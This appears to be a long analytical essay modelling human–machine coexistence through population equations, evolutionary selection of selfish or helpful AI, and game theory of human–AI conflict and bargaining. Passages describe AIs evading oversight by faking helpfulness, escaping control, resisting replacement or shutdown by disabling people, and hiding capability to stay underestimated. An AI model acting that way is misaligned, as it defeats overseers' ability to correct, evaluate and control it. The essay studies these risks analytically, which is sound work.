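To find out when both persist, imagine that humans are nearly gone and machines have filled their capacity. The machines then use up a·K_M of the room that humans need. The few remaining humans can increase only if this leaves some over, and the same reasoning applies to machines. Stable coexistence therefore needs both of these conditions:

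K_H > a·K_M and K_M > b·K_H

If humans and machines needed exactly the same things in the same amounts, *a* and *b* would both equal 1. Coexistence would then require each capacity to be larger than the other, which is impossible. Two populations that depend on the same limited resource in the same way cannot both persist, a principle known as competitive exclusion or Gause's law. The Russian biologist Georgii Gause demonstrated it in the 1930s with single-celled animals in test tubes. When two species fed on the same bacteria, one died out. When he paired the species that had died out with a third that fed mostly near the bottom of the tube, both survived. Seneca Effect calls Gause's law robust but adds that everything depends on how we define the same niche.

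Suppose the environment could support 10 units of humans or 100 units of machines, and humans use so little of what machines need that *b* is practically zero. The human population then settles at K_H − a·K_M, which is 10 − 100*a*, so humans die out if *a* is 0.1 or more.

| Machine capacity | Overlap *a* | Human capacity that machines use up | Humans in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
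| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 15 | 0 |

At an overlap of 0.05, humans persist alongside 100 units of machines, but at half their earlier number. At an overlap of 0.2, they die out. They also die out at 0.05 if machine capacity grows to 300, even though each machine takes no more than before.

The largest overlap that humans can survive is K_H/K_M, the ratio of human capacity to machine capacity. If human capacity is 10, this limit is 0.1 when machine capacity is 100 and about 0.033 when it is 300. Each doubling of machine capacity halves the limit, so an arrangement that worked for decades could fail even if no individual machine began using more of what humans need. Machine capacity might double many times in a singularity, so peaceful coexistence with a few machines is weak evidence that humans could coexist with many.

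The tolerable overlap does not shrink if human capacity grows in proportion to machine capacity, for example because machines improve farming. If K_H rose from 10 to 30 while K_M rose from 100 to 300, humans could still survive any overlap below 0.1. The equations also leave out decisions, such as people refusing to connect another data centre to the grid, or machines protecting people or killing them. They are best read as describing what happens if both sides just keep expanding.

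### Whether machines would live somewhere else

Optimists can argue that machine growth need not reduce the human population, because the overlap *a* is an average over all machines. Suppose machine capacity grows from 100 to 300 by adding 200 units in orbit that use nothing people need. The machines on Earth still use up 5 units of human capacity, so the average overlap falls to about 0.017 and the human population stays at 5.

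Haseltine makes an argument of this kind. According to Huffman's summary of the essay in *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between AI and Humans?* (2026), space is probably a better habitat for AI than Earth because it has abundant energy and material. Machines would then have little reason to wipe out living things to get the Earth's share of these. Haseltine doesn't promise this, writing in a passage Huffman quotes that "possible outcomes range from extinction to partnership". Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) also puts machines far ahead of people in using the solar system's resources. But it also expresses the hope that machines will prepare the way for human settlements there, which would bring back some of the overlap between the two.

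Machines would have a physical reason to leave Earth, because their waste heat would warm it. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson points out that practically all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. His *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) puts humanity's energy use at the time at about 19 terawatts, and estimates that this heat alone would warm the Earth's surface by 3°C if use reached about 4,800 terawatts. That would take eight doublings, or about 280 years at 2% growth a year. If machines pushed growth to 20% a year, it would take about 30 years. So there would still be some overlap between humans and machines on Earth, because machines that used none of our food or farmland would still heat the air we live in. Computers can also work in temperatures that would kill people and crops, so people would probably suffer first.

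James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things keep the Earth habitable, was hopeful about coexistence. Mind Matters (2019) reports that he expected hyper-intelligent machines to need a cool planet as much as we do, and therefore the organic life that cools it. This would be a reason to keep forests and plankton, but not necessarily people. Mind Matters doubts that "partners" is the right word, since Lovelock also suggested that we might be the machines' pets or plants.

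The main reply to the space argument is that machines would start on Earth. In the equations, the outcome depends on whether the overlap falls faster than machine capacity rises. While machines built an industry large enough to leave, their capacity on Earth would rise and most of them would still be here. Emigration would come too late if humans had already died out. A better habitat elsewhere also doesn't empty the old one. People spread out of Africa tens of thousands of years ago, and well over a billion live there today.

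The space argument is therefore a good reason to think that machines would not need the Earth forever, but a much weaker reason to expect that people would survive the first few decades.

### Hendrycks on selfish machines

In the competition equations, each machine's demands stay the same, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution would make machines harder to coexist with over time. He thinks competition between companies and between armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour can evolve without bad intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, and the mothers then mate again sooner, so genes for kindness to all cubs would soon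 die out.

Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it tends to do better and competitors copy it. Similarly, an owner is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to switch off than one that has become part of everything the owner does. AIs that are willing to break the law and hard to switch off can therefore become more common even if nobody wants them to.

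A small advantage compounds over generations. Suppose companies copy the less scrupulous of two agents 10% more often in each generation. Starting from equal numbers, it makes up over 99% of the population after 50 generations (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117). Hendrycks thinks AI might eventually go through several generations in minutes. But if regulators or customers catch and withdraw a tenth of the unscrupulous agents in each generation, the advantage disappears (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). The argument therefore depends on how often people can detect the bad behaviour and whether they act on it.

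It also depends on a very broad definition of selfishness. Hendrycks says that an AI which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey with a section that draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also counts as selfish AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Selection will almost certainly favour some AIs that are selfish in this sense, but many of them would be ordinary commercial products. Whether they would deprive people of food or power is a separate question.

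Boudry and Friederich make the main published objection to Hendrycks's case in *The Selfish Machine?*. Boudry accepts part of that case. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in nature, and considers it a better-founded worry than instrumental goals. But he doesn't think AI is evolving in the relevant way. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he compares developing AI to domesticating animals, arguing that companies and their customers can select AI systems for being helpful and unaggressive, just as breeders selected dogs for friendliness and obedience. He expects this to hold even in a highly competitive race.

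The comparison between dog breeding and AI training holds as long as breeders can see which traits they are selecting. A dog can't fake a friendly temperament for years, but Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful, and that trainers who reward answers they believe to be true may end up rewarding flattery. Breeders also have to stay in control, which they haven't always done. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs and have lived wild in Australia for more than 3,000 years.

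If AI systems took over the design of their successors, people would no longer be the breeders. Boudry's comparison therefore fits the present better than a singularity, since people were still supplying the central ideas in late 2026. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is settled either. He proposes better goals and built-in limits for AI systems, and institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection. Selection might even favour helpful machines under some conditions, which Lo and Zhao have tried to identify with a model.

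### A model of mutual benefit

In the competition equations, each population can only harm the other. Chakraborty, a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, allows for mutualism, in which each benefits the other. People supply AI systems with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI systems supply people with memory, prediction and physical help. The general equation is:

dx/dt = b − A·x − ν·x³

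Here *x* lists the condition of every person and AI system, and *b* is support from outside. The matrix *A* represents the forces that restrain growth, including governance, minus the mutual benefits. The cubic term keeps anything from growing without limit. Chakraborty proves that the system settles into the same state wherever it starts if the restraints sufficiently outweigh the mutual benefits.

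This result is limited because Chakraborty calls any state in which nothing changes a "coexistence equilibrium", whether or not people do well in it. Chakraborty also derives the equation by assuming that society always changes in ways that raise a score, which rewards safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development, and penalises conflict. This assumption leaves out companies that would gain by lowering the score.

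The simulations use a simpler version with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. A coexistence index is close to 1 when the first three are high and conflict is low. It reached 0.991 with moderate governance. With no governance, AI came to dominate and the index fell to 0.320. With excessive governance, AI did not dominate at all, but the index was still only 0.352, partly because it counts thriving AI as part of coexistence. People who mainly want to survive and stay in charge might not mind a low score caused by limited AI development.

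Chakraborty also ran the simulation from 1,225 starting points, a grid of 35 levels of AI development by 35 levels of governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7.0% to a state in which both sides stay locked into a relationship with little benefit. The starting level of AI development mattered most, and high levels led to domination. In the competition equations, by contrast, two populations reach the same balance from any starting numbers above zero if both conditions for coexistence hold.

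The 52.5% is a share of evenly spaced grid points, not a probability that humans and machines will coexist, because nobody knows where on the grid the real world is or whether the grid covers the right range. The sensitivity results are more informative. The coexistence index depended most on the strength of mutualism on the human side (0.241) and the AI side (0.227), followed by conflict arising from inequality between them (0.215) and the rate at which governance recovers (0.179). More mutualism on the AI side helped only up to a point, after which domination increased.

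Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of internal consistency, not measurements of real societies. An uncalibrated model can still show that lasting coexistence is compatible with a stated set of assumptions, which is enough to refute the claim that unequal populations must always exclude one another. It can also show which assumptions the result depends on most, here the ones about mutual benefit. Chakraborty concludes that coexistence fails when the benefits become lopsided. Machines that could make their own chips, electricity and training data would no longer need people, while people might need machines more than ever. Chakraborty leaves changes in each side's dependence on the other to future work.

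## Whether natural selection would favour machines that help people

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler called it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. People would feed the machines, repair them and help them to reproduce.

The comparison is hardly comforting, because people also depend on cattle and chickens. Butler doesn't seem to have been comforted either. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* quotes another passage of the letter, in which he calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine.

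The biophysicist Gregory Stock gave Butler's hopeful argument a modern form in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026). People already work long hours, and cheaply, to build data centres, make chips and mine rare earths for AI. Stock sees no reason for a superintelligence to get rid of such useful servants, who would also be insurance against unforeseen crises. Like Haseltine, he thinks machines would prefer space to Earth.

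Butler and Stock explain why machines as a group would be worse off without people, but not why any particular machine would help them. Suppose that helpful AI systems make people richer, and people spend the money on more data centres. All AI systems can then use the data centres, including systems that helped nobody. Those systems get the same benefit without doing the work, so they multiply faster than the helpful ones. Selfish machines could therefore outcompete helpful ones, as Hendrycks fears, even if every machine needed people.

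In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management worked out when helpful machines could spread despite having selfish rivals. Lo is known for applying evolutionary ideas to financial markets. In their model, helping people can benefit a machine lineage if it is repaired after a disaster as a result and its selfish rivals are not.

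### Helping as insurance

In the model, a lineage consists of many instances that share the same inherited behaviour. Each instance is a fixed amount of computing power. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to make more copies, while an aligned instance uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health. "Aligned" refers only to this behaviour, not to any goals the system may have.

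Instances of one lineage may share the same weights, hardware and power supply, so a single failure can hit all of them together. Four quantities then decide whether helping pays:

- *p* is the chance of such a shared failure in any one generation.
- *c* is the cost of helping, as a fraction of the resources that an instance could have spent on copies.
- *s* is people's targeting accuracy, the chance that they repair an aligned instance after a failure. They repair a self-directed one with chance 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they never make a mistake, and at *s* = 0.5 they choose blindly.
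- *h* is how well the lineage can repair itself, as a fraction of what human repair provides.

Suppose a failure comes once in 50 generations on average (*p* = 0.02), helping reduces an instance's growth by 10% (*c* = 0.10), and people repair exactly those instances that helped. Suppose also that human repair restores an instance fully and self-repair is 3% as effective. A lineage in which 17% of instances help loses 1.7% of its growth in each normal generation. After 49 of these, it is 43% as large as a purely selfish rival that started at the same size. When the failure comes, the rival keeps 3% of its instances, while the helpful lineage keeps 20%, because people also repair the 17% that helped. The helpful lineage ends up nearly three times as large as its rival (0.43 × 20/3 ≈ 2.9).

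Helping slows a lineage's growth in most generations but protects it in bad ones, when a selfish lineage nearly dies out. Because growth compounds, the selfish lineage needs a great many good generations to make up for one bad one. But a lineage can also help too much. If every instance helped, the lineage would end up only about a fifth as large as the selfish one.

Natural selection favours the share of helpful instances that gives a lineage the fastest growth in the long run. If people repair machines but don't otherwise reward them, and *s* is above 0.5, Lo and Zhao show that this share is:

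favoured share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The second is the value lost because people sometimes repair selfish instances by mistake, and the third is the value lost because the lineage can repair itself.

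If people choose blindly, selection favours machines that give no help, even if machines could never recover without people. This leaves a gap in Butler's argument, because dependence protects people only if they can tell which machines have helped them and treat those machines better.

### How much help people would need

In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population eventually shrinks if the share of AI activity that helps people stays below a required level. They assume that human population growth has two parts, the growth there would be without AI and an effect of AI that gets stronger as machines come to outnumber people. Helpful activity raises human growth, and self-directed activity lowers it.

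With perfect targeting and the same failure rate and cost as before, the favoured share is 0.2 − 0.98*h*. Suppose that human survival requires a share of 0.15 and that the machine population could outgrow the human population without human repair.

| Self-repair, relative to human repair | Favoured share of helpful instances | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.17 | They coexist with a growing machine population |
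| 10% | 0.10 | They decline towards zero |
| 20.4% or more | 0 | They decline towards zero |

These rows are calculated from Lo and Zhao's formulas, although Lo and Zhao do report the point near 20% at which helping disappears. The second row is the most worrying because the machines would not look hostile, since one instance in ten would still be doing something useful for people while the human population shrank. The assumption that machines can outgrow people unaided is also easy to satisfy. At 3% self-repair, 10% growth in machine numbers in each normal generation would be more than enough.

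A required share of 0.15 is also generous. If there is no limit to how strongly machines can affect people, this share means that a helpful instance does people nearly six times as much good as a self-directed one does harm (0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7). If the good and the harm were equal, half of all instances would have to help people for humans to survive. Repair could never achieve that share in the example, because the favoured share can't exceed *p*/*c*, which is 0.2.

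People would also have to be very good at telling machines apart. With 3% self-repair, the favoured share reaches 0.15 only if people's accuracy is above about 98%. Even if machines couldn't repair themselves at all, accuracy below about 86% would lead to no help.

Lo and Zhao tested how often repair alone would produce enough help by drawing 400,000 combinations of failure rate, cost, accuracy and required share from ranges they considered illustrative. They set self-repair to zero, which favours people. Only 2.4% of the combinations produced enough help. Relaxing any one of the four ranges raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and relaxing all four raised it to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao warn against reading these figures as probabilities, but the low initial share suggests that several conditions have to be met at once.

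Besides offering repairs, people can pay, as customers, for machines that are useful to them in normal times. If such rewards, after allowing for mistakes in targeting, make up for all the resources that helping uses, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps, even without its value as insurance. When Lo and Zhao added a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal resources, the share of combinations that passed rose from 2.4% to 36.4%. Ordinary payment therefore seems a better hope for people than repairs after a disaster, as long as people still have something to pay with and the machines want it.

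### How the incentive could disappear

Even an arrangement that works may not last, because natural selection also acts on the conditions that hold it up.

Machines could invest in repairing themselves. In the example, a lineage that helps people with a tenth of its instances uses 1% of its resources to do so, and people repair that tenth in return. If investing the same 1% in spare parts and backup power would save more than a tenth of the instances, selection favours lineages that do that instead. Helping is the better use of resources up to that threshold, beyond which the favoured share of helpful instances drops abruptly to zero.

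Growth in the number of machines could have the same effect without any new technology. If people have a fixed capacity for repair, such as a certain number of engineers and spare chips, doubling the machine population halves the human repair each machine can expect and so doubles the relative value of self-repair. Starting from 3%, one doubling raises that value to 6% and brings the favoured share to 0.14, below the required 0.15. After three doublings, the value is 24% and selection favours no help. This argument applies to repairs that use up labour or parts, but not to software patches, which can fix a million copies as easily as one.

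People might also stop checking which machines deserve repair. Checking takes time and money, and people who never check also benefit from helpful machines. If everyone benefits equally, those who don't check do better, and checking dies out. If people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it. If too few do, machines gain nothing by helping, so checking brings no benefit.

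This last argument is the least convincing as a forecast. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, so it would die out only over human generations. Societies often deal with free riding by making everybody pay, as they do for food inspection, and a government could fund AI inspection the same way. But the incentive to free ride is real, because a company that evaluates its machines carefully bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit.

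### Machines that cannot recover alone

Butler comes closest to being right about machines that can't repair themselves at all. In the model, such machines cannot drive the human population to zero. If the human population falls, people repair less, so each failure destroys more of the machines. Fewer machines do less harm to people, so the human population can recover.

Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which the favoured share was 0.20 and human survival required 0.32. The machines multiplied and the human population fell. Then the machine population collapsed for lack of repair, people recovered, and the machines began to multiply again. People survived because the machines were fragile, even though the machines treated them no more kindly. The proof sets no minimum for the number of people left before the recovery, and it does not cover what their lives would be like. Today's AI systems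 still depend heavily on people, but this protection would disappear if they learned to maintain themselves.

Once machines can partly repair themselves, the two populations can end up in a race. As the human population grows, it can repair more machines, which makes helping people more worthwhile. A growing machine population affects people more strongly, which harms them as long as too few machines help. Lo and Zhao ran this version 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the random failures. In 52% of the runs, humans prevailed within ten human generations: the favoured share of helping machines rose above the required level, and the human population kept growing from then on.

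Early luck mattered a great deal, because early disasters for the machines gave the human population time to grow. In one run, machines suffered five shared failures in the first human generation, and the favoured share passed the required level in the fourth. In another, they suffered only one and multiplied faster, and the human population declined towards zero.

The 52% depends on the numbers that Lo and Zhao chose, including a 10% chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, which is twice the highest rate in the main range of their 400,000 combinations. It is therefore not an estimate of humanity's chances, and its closeness to Chakraborty's 52.5% is a coincidence. The runs do show that the same machines and people can end up coexisting or not, depending on chance.

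### Helpfulness imposed by control

While people still decide which systems to run, they can restrict machines that behave selfishly rather than leave the outcome to repair and luck. Lo and Zhao represent this restriction as a penalty, the fraction by which people cut the replication of any system they judge to be self-directed.

A harsher penalty isn't always better. Suppose that helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, and that evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Honest helpers then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfish systems grow faster even after the penalty. Above it, fakes grow faster, because evaluators sometimes punish honest helpers by mistake. At a penalty of 90%, an honest helper keeps about 82% of its potential growth (0.9 × 0.91), while a successful fake keeps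 85%.

Suppose people avoid this trap and the machines really do help. If human control then ends, perhaps because machines can obtain their own hardware, selection again favours whatever spreads fastest under the new conditions. If people then treat all machines alike, helping reduces a machine's reproduction and brings it no benefit. If fully helpful machines reproduce 5% less than selfish ones in each AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish machines falls to about 8% of its earlier value within one human generation (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

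If people keep repairing the machines that help them, the decline can be much slower, which is dangerous because people could easily conclude that the machines had become reliably kind. In three simulated cases, the average helpful share was still at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended, although selection favoured long-run shares of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, the last well below the one-third that people needed to survive. Machines typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to their long-run share. That would take centuries if a generation lasted about six months, or two to six years if it lasted one day.

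People could also lose control of machines without anyone deciding to give it up. To restrict machines, people need skills and equipment that work without them, and these are expensive to maintain. Lo and Zhao calculate that the share of people who stay independent of AI settles at the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation, divided by the cost of independence. If the chance is 3% and the cost is 30%, a tenth of people stay independent. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people could manage without it.

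Stock describes where this might lead, although he doesn't believe in doomsday. If a superintelligence wanted to be rid of people, he suggests, it could serve them for a century while they built it into everything they do. Then it would turn itself off, and the world would go dark. This reverses the dependence in Butler's letter, where people are safe because machines need them.

### What the model leaves out

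Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed machines harm people, rather than deriving AI's effects on people from an account of food, land, work or income. If the harm were small enough, the required share would be zero or less, and people could survive alongside machines that never helped them. Stock's claim that machines would rather live in space amounts to saying that the harm is small. The model can't settle whether machines would take what people need, because Lo and Zhao build an answer into it.

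It also measures success by population alone. A machine that made people healthier and happier but led them to have fewer children would count as harmful. It assumes unlimited resources, so both populations can keep growing forever and competitive exclusion never arises.

Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the formulas either. Lo and Zhao point out that there is no record of the kind of failure they consider, which destroys every unrepaired instance. Ordinary outages don't count, because engineers can restart a model from a stored copy, and they generally restart the whole service regardless of which instances had been helpful. The result also depends on how long a generation lasts, so faster self-improvement could weaken the insurance. If companies released models four times as often and disasters were no more frequent, the chance of a disaster in each generation would fall to about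 a quarter. The most help that repair could sustain would fall with it, unless the disadvantage of helping in each generation shrank too.

The assumption that instances act independently may be even more fragile. Independence lets a lineage keep 17% of its instances helping while the rest copy themselves. Copies of one model could easily behave alike, and if they all made the same choice in each generation, selection would favour either complete helpfulness or none. In the example with perfect targeting, complete helpfulness would win only if self-repair stayed below about 0.6% of human repair. At 3%, which allowed coexistence when instances acted independently, no machine would help.

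Finally, nothing in the main model plans ahead. The result about insurance is more surprising because it requires no foresight or goodwill. But the lack of planning is an odd assumption about a superintelligence. Selection can favour insurance only against failures that keep happening, whereas a machine that planned might keep people around in case of an unprecedented disaster, as Stock suggests. It might equally help people only until it had built its own means of repair.

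A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), studies systems that direct their own evolution by producing variants of themselves, testing them and keeping the best. If learning works well enough, such systems adapt faster than natural selection alone would allow. But if the test measures the wrong thing, searching through more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Such machines would make the 98% accuracy that people needed in the earlier example harder to maintain, because they could search for whatever made them look helpful.

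## Whether humans and machines with different goals would fight or bargain

A superintelligence, unlike the machines in Lo and Zhao's main model, would probably consider how people might react, while people tried to guess what it would do. Game theory studies such choices, in which each side's best move can depend on the other's. It can explain how two sides end up in a fight that leaves both worse off.

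Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that present law pushes humans and AIs towards such a fight. Their article deals with AIs that have goals people don't share, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. People can switch off much weaker systems, and much stronger ones might have no reason to bargain.

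### The game under present law

In the game, "humans" and "AIs" each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. AIs might do this with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and humans might do it by switching an AI off or retraining it. By this definition, a company may attack an AI by replacing an old model.

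An AI is legally its owner's property, so the owner is free to replace it. If the AI's goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has a good reason to do so. The AI can't offer to pursue its own goals in its spare time, since the owner is entitled to all of its time and everything it earns. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would help the owner. An AI that wanted to keep its goals would therefore have a reason to disable anyone who might intervene, not just its owner. This means that everyone shares the risk of the AI fighting back, even though the benefit of replacing it goes to the owner.

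Salib and Goldstein give each outcome a payoff, with the AIs' payoff first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Conflict between humans and AIs can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore AIs, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it wouldn't expect punishment to leave it worse off.

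The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains a lot by taking what the loser would have used, and that attacking is better than having to defend. If an unanswered attack brought only 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do best to leave the other alone as long as the other did the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that relations between humans and AIs might be like this, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. Their matrix therefore shows how different goals could trap both sides in a fight, without showing that this will happen.

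### Why a right not to be harmed would not be enough

An obvious remedy is to forbid people from deleting AIs or changing their goals without consent. Owners could still make the AIs work for them around the clock. In this version of the game, humans choose whether to exploit AIs or ignore them, and AIs choose whether to attack or obey. If humans exploit and AIs obey, the AIs get 1,500, up from nothing before, and humans get 3,500.

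This does prevent the fight. As long as humans exploit AIs, AIs get more from obeying than from attacking (1,500 against 1,000), and humans get more from exploiting obedient AIs than from ignoring them (3,500 against 3,000). But the peace would break down if people became kinder and left AIs alone, because AIs would then do better by attacking (5,000 against 3,000).

It is also fragile, because it works only if there is more than 4,000 to share. Humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999, no such right can keep the peace, even though attacking is less attractive than before.

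AIs might not trust humans to uphold the right. It takes from humans whatever it gives to AIs, so humans would gain by withdrawing it later. They would be especially tempted to do so if they saw AIs becoming stronger.

### How trade could change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, because contracts can benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Under current law, the other party could take the vaccine and refuse to provide the computing time, or the AI's owner could confiscate that time.

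Suppose each side gets 3 from an honest exchange and 1 from no exchange. Someone who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Cheating is then the best choice for both, so nobody trades. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, and both sides do best by trading honestly.

A contract not to wipe each other out would be useless, because after a breach there might be no courts left to enforce it. The proposal relies instead on a huge number of small deals that ordinary courts could enforce. AIs would also need the right to own property, because otherwise their owners could take their earnings. They would need the right to sue people who damaged them, because otherwise an offer of a contract could really be a threat. Corporations can already make contracts, own property and sue. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs reproduce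 freely, improve themselves freely or keep their activities private, because AIs could use these freedoms to gain power quickly or secretly. The argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

Each deal earns a side only 3, but trade can continue, and after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001. That is more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, which would have ended the game.

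This calculation treats a gain far in the future as worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that is too optimistic. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 (3/0.001), and attacking is better. They could reply that humans and AIs might make billions of deals a year, so the drop in value from one deal to the next would be tiny.

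The calculation also assumes that an attacker loses everything it earned from earlier trade. A real attacker would probably keep much of it, so a machine deciding whether to attack should compare the value of future trade with what it could seize. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game with no fixed last round. If machines could foresee a date after which people would have nothing to offer them, they would have less reason to keep the peace as that date approached. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage would keep human work valuable for a long time, but accept that rights would stop protecting people if it didn't.

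Even if trade is worth more than conquest, the two sides may still fight. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. Then a side should trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it can accept a risk of up to 83%, but at 5,100 it can accept only 9%. Trust matters most when the gains from trade are modest. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights early, while people could still gain more by forcing them to work, because giving something up is more convincing than making a promise.

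They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. The economist Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment he ran with Moses Shayo, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but neither case involved one side that was about to become many times as capable as the other.

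### Why there should usually be a bargain

The matrix leaves out negotiation, which is common between enemies. In a 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war, given that war destroys things both sides want. There should be some division of those things that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein (2025) applies this puzzle to AI in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*

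Two sides can both prefer a bargain to a war even if they dislike each other and share no goals. Suppose that they have 100 units of resources to divide, that each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and that war would destroy 20 units. Each side can then expect 40 units from war (0.5 × 80), so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. A stronger side could demand more. With a 70% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 56 units and the weaker side on at least 24, which would still leave 20 to bargain over.

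One reason wars happen is that the sides can disagree about who would win. Suppose humans and AIs have 100 units of resources to share, and a war would destroy a fifth of them and leave the rest to the winner. If humans think they have a 70% chance of winning and AIs think they have a 60% chance, humans will insist on at least 56 units and AIs on at least 48. That adds up to 104, so no bargain is possible. The same is true whenever the two estimates add up to more than 125%. If war would destroy more, the sides can disagree more about the odds and still reach a bargain. If it would destroy half of everything, no disagreement about the odds could rule out a bargain.

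Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a system would fight. There have been no wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and nobody knows how well weapons designed against people would work against software. It is also hard to see how an AI reaches its decisions, and the AI may behave differently outside the conditions in which engineers tested it.

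These factors would make the outcome hard to predict, but two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds reasons they might disagree: AIs may reason very differently from people, both sides may bluff, and people who think of AI as just a tool may feel certain of winning. An AI could correct that last mistake by showing what it can do, but if it expects to be much stronger next year, it may prefer to be underestimated for now.

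### How a shift in power can break the bargain

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war can still fight if those odds are changing. Suppose that humans and machines have 100 units to divide now and another 100 later. Each side loses 20 units by fighting, and whoever wins a war now takes all 200. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning now, so they can expect 140 units from war (0.8 × 200 − 20), and the machines can expect 20.

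If humans don't attack, the machines grow stronger, and humans' chance of winning falls to 10%. The machines can then expect 70 from a later war (0.9 × 100 − 20), so they won't accept less than 70 of the later 100 units, leaving at most 30 for humans. Even if the machines let humans have all 100 units now, humans can get at most 130 from peace. That is less than the 140 they can expect from attacking now, so they attack.

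This is wasteful, because both sides would prefer a deal in which humans got 150 and the machines 50. But humans could get 150 only if the machines left them 50 units in the second period, when the machines could get more by fighting. The machines would promise those 50 units now but have no reason to keep the promise later. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because nothing could hold one side to it later.

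If humans' chance of winning falls only to 40%, the machines can expect 40 from a later war, so they can't hold out for more than that. Humans could then get up to 160 from peace, so a bargain is possible.

| Humans' later chance of winning | Least the machines accept later | Most humans can get from peace | What humans expect from war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 160 | 140 |
| 20% | 60 | 140 | 140 |
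| 10% | 70 | 130 | 140 |

The machines have the same goals in every row. Only the growth of their power differs, and it determines whether humans attack. Different goals give the two sides something to divide, but rapid growth in the machines' capability prevents them from dividing it peacefully.

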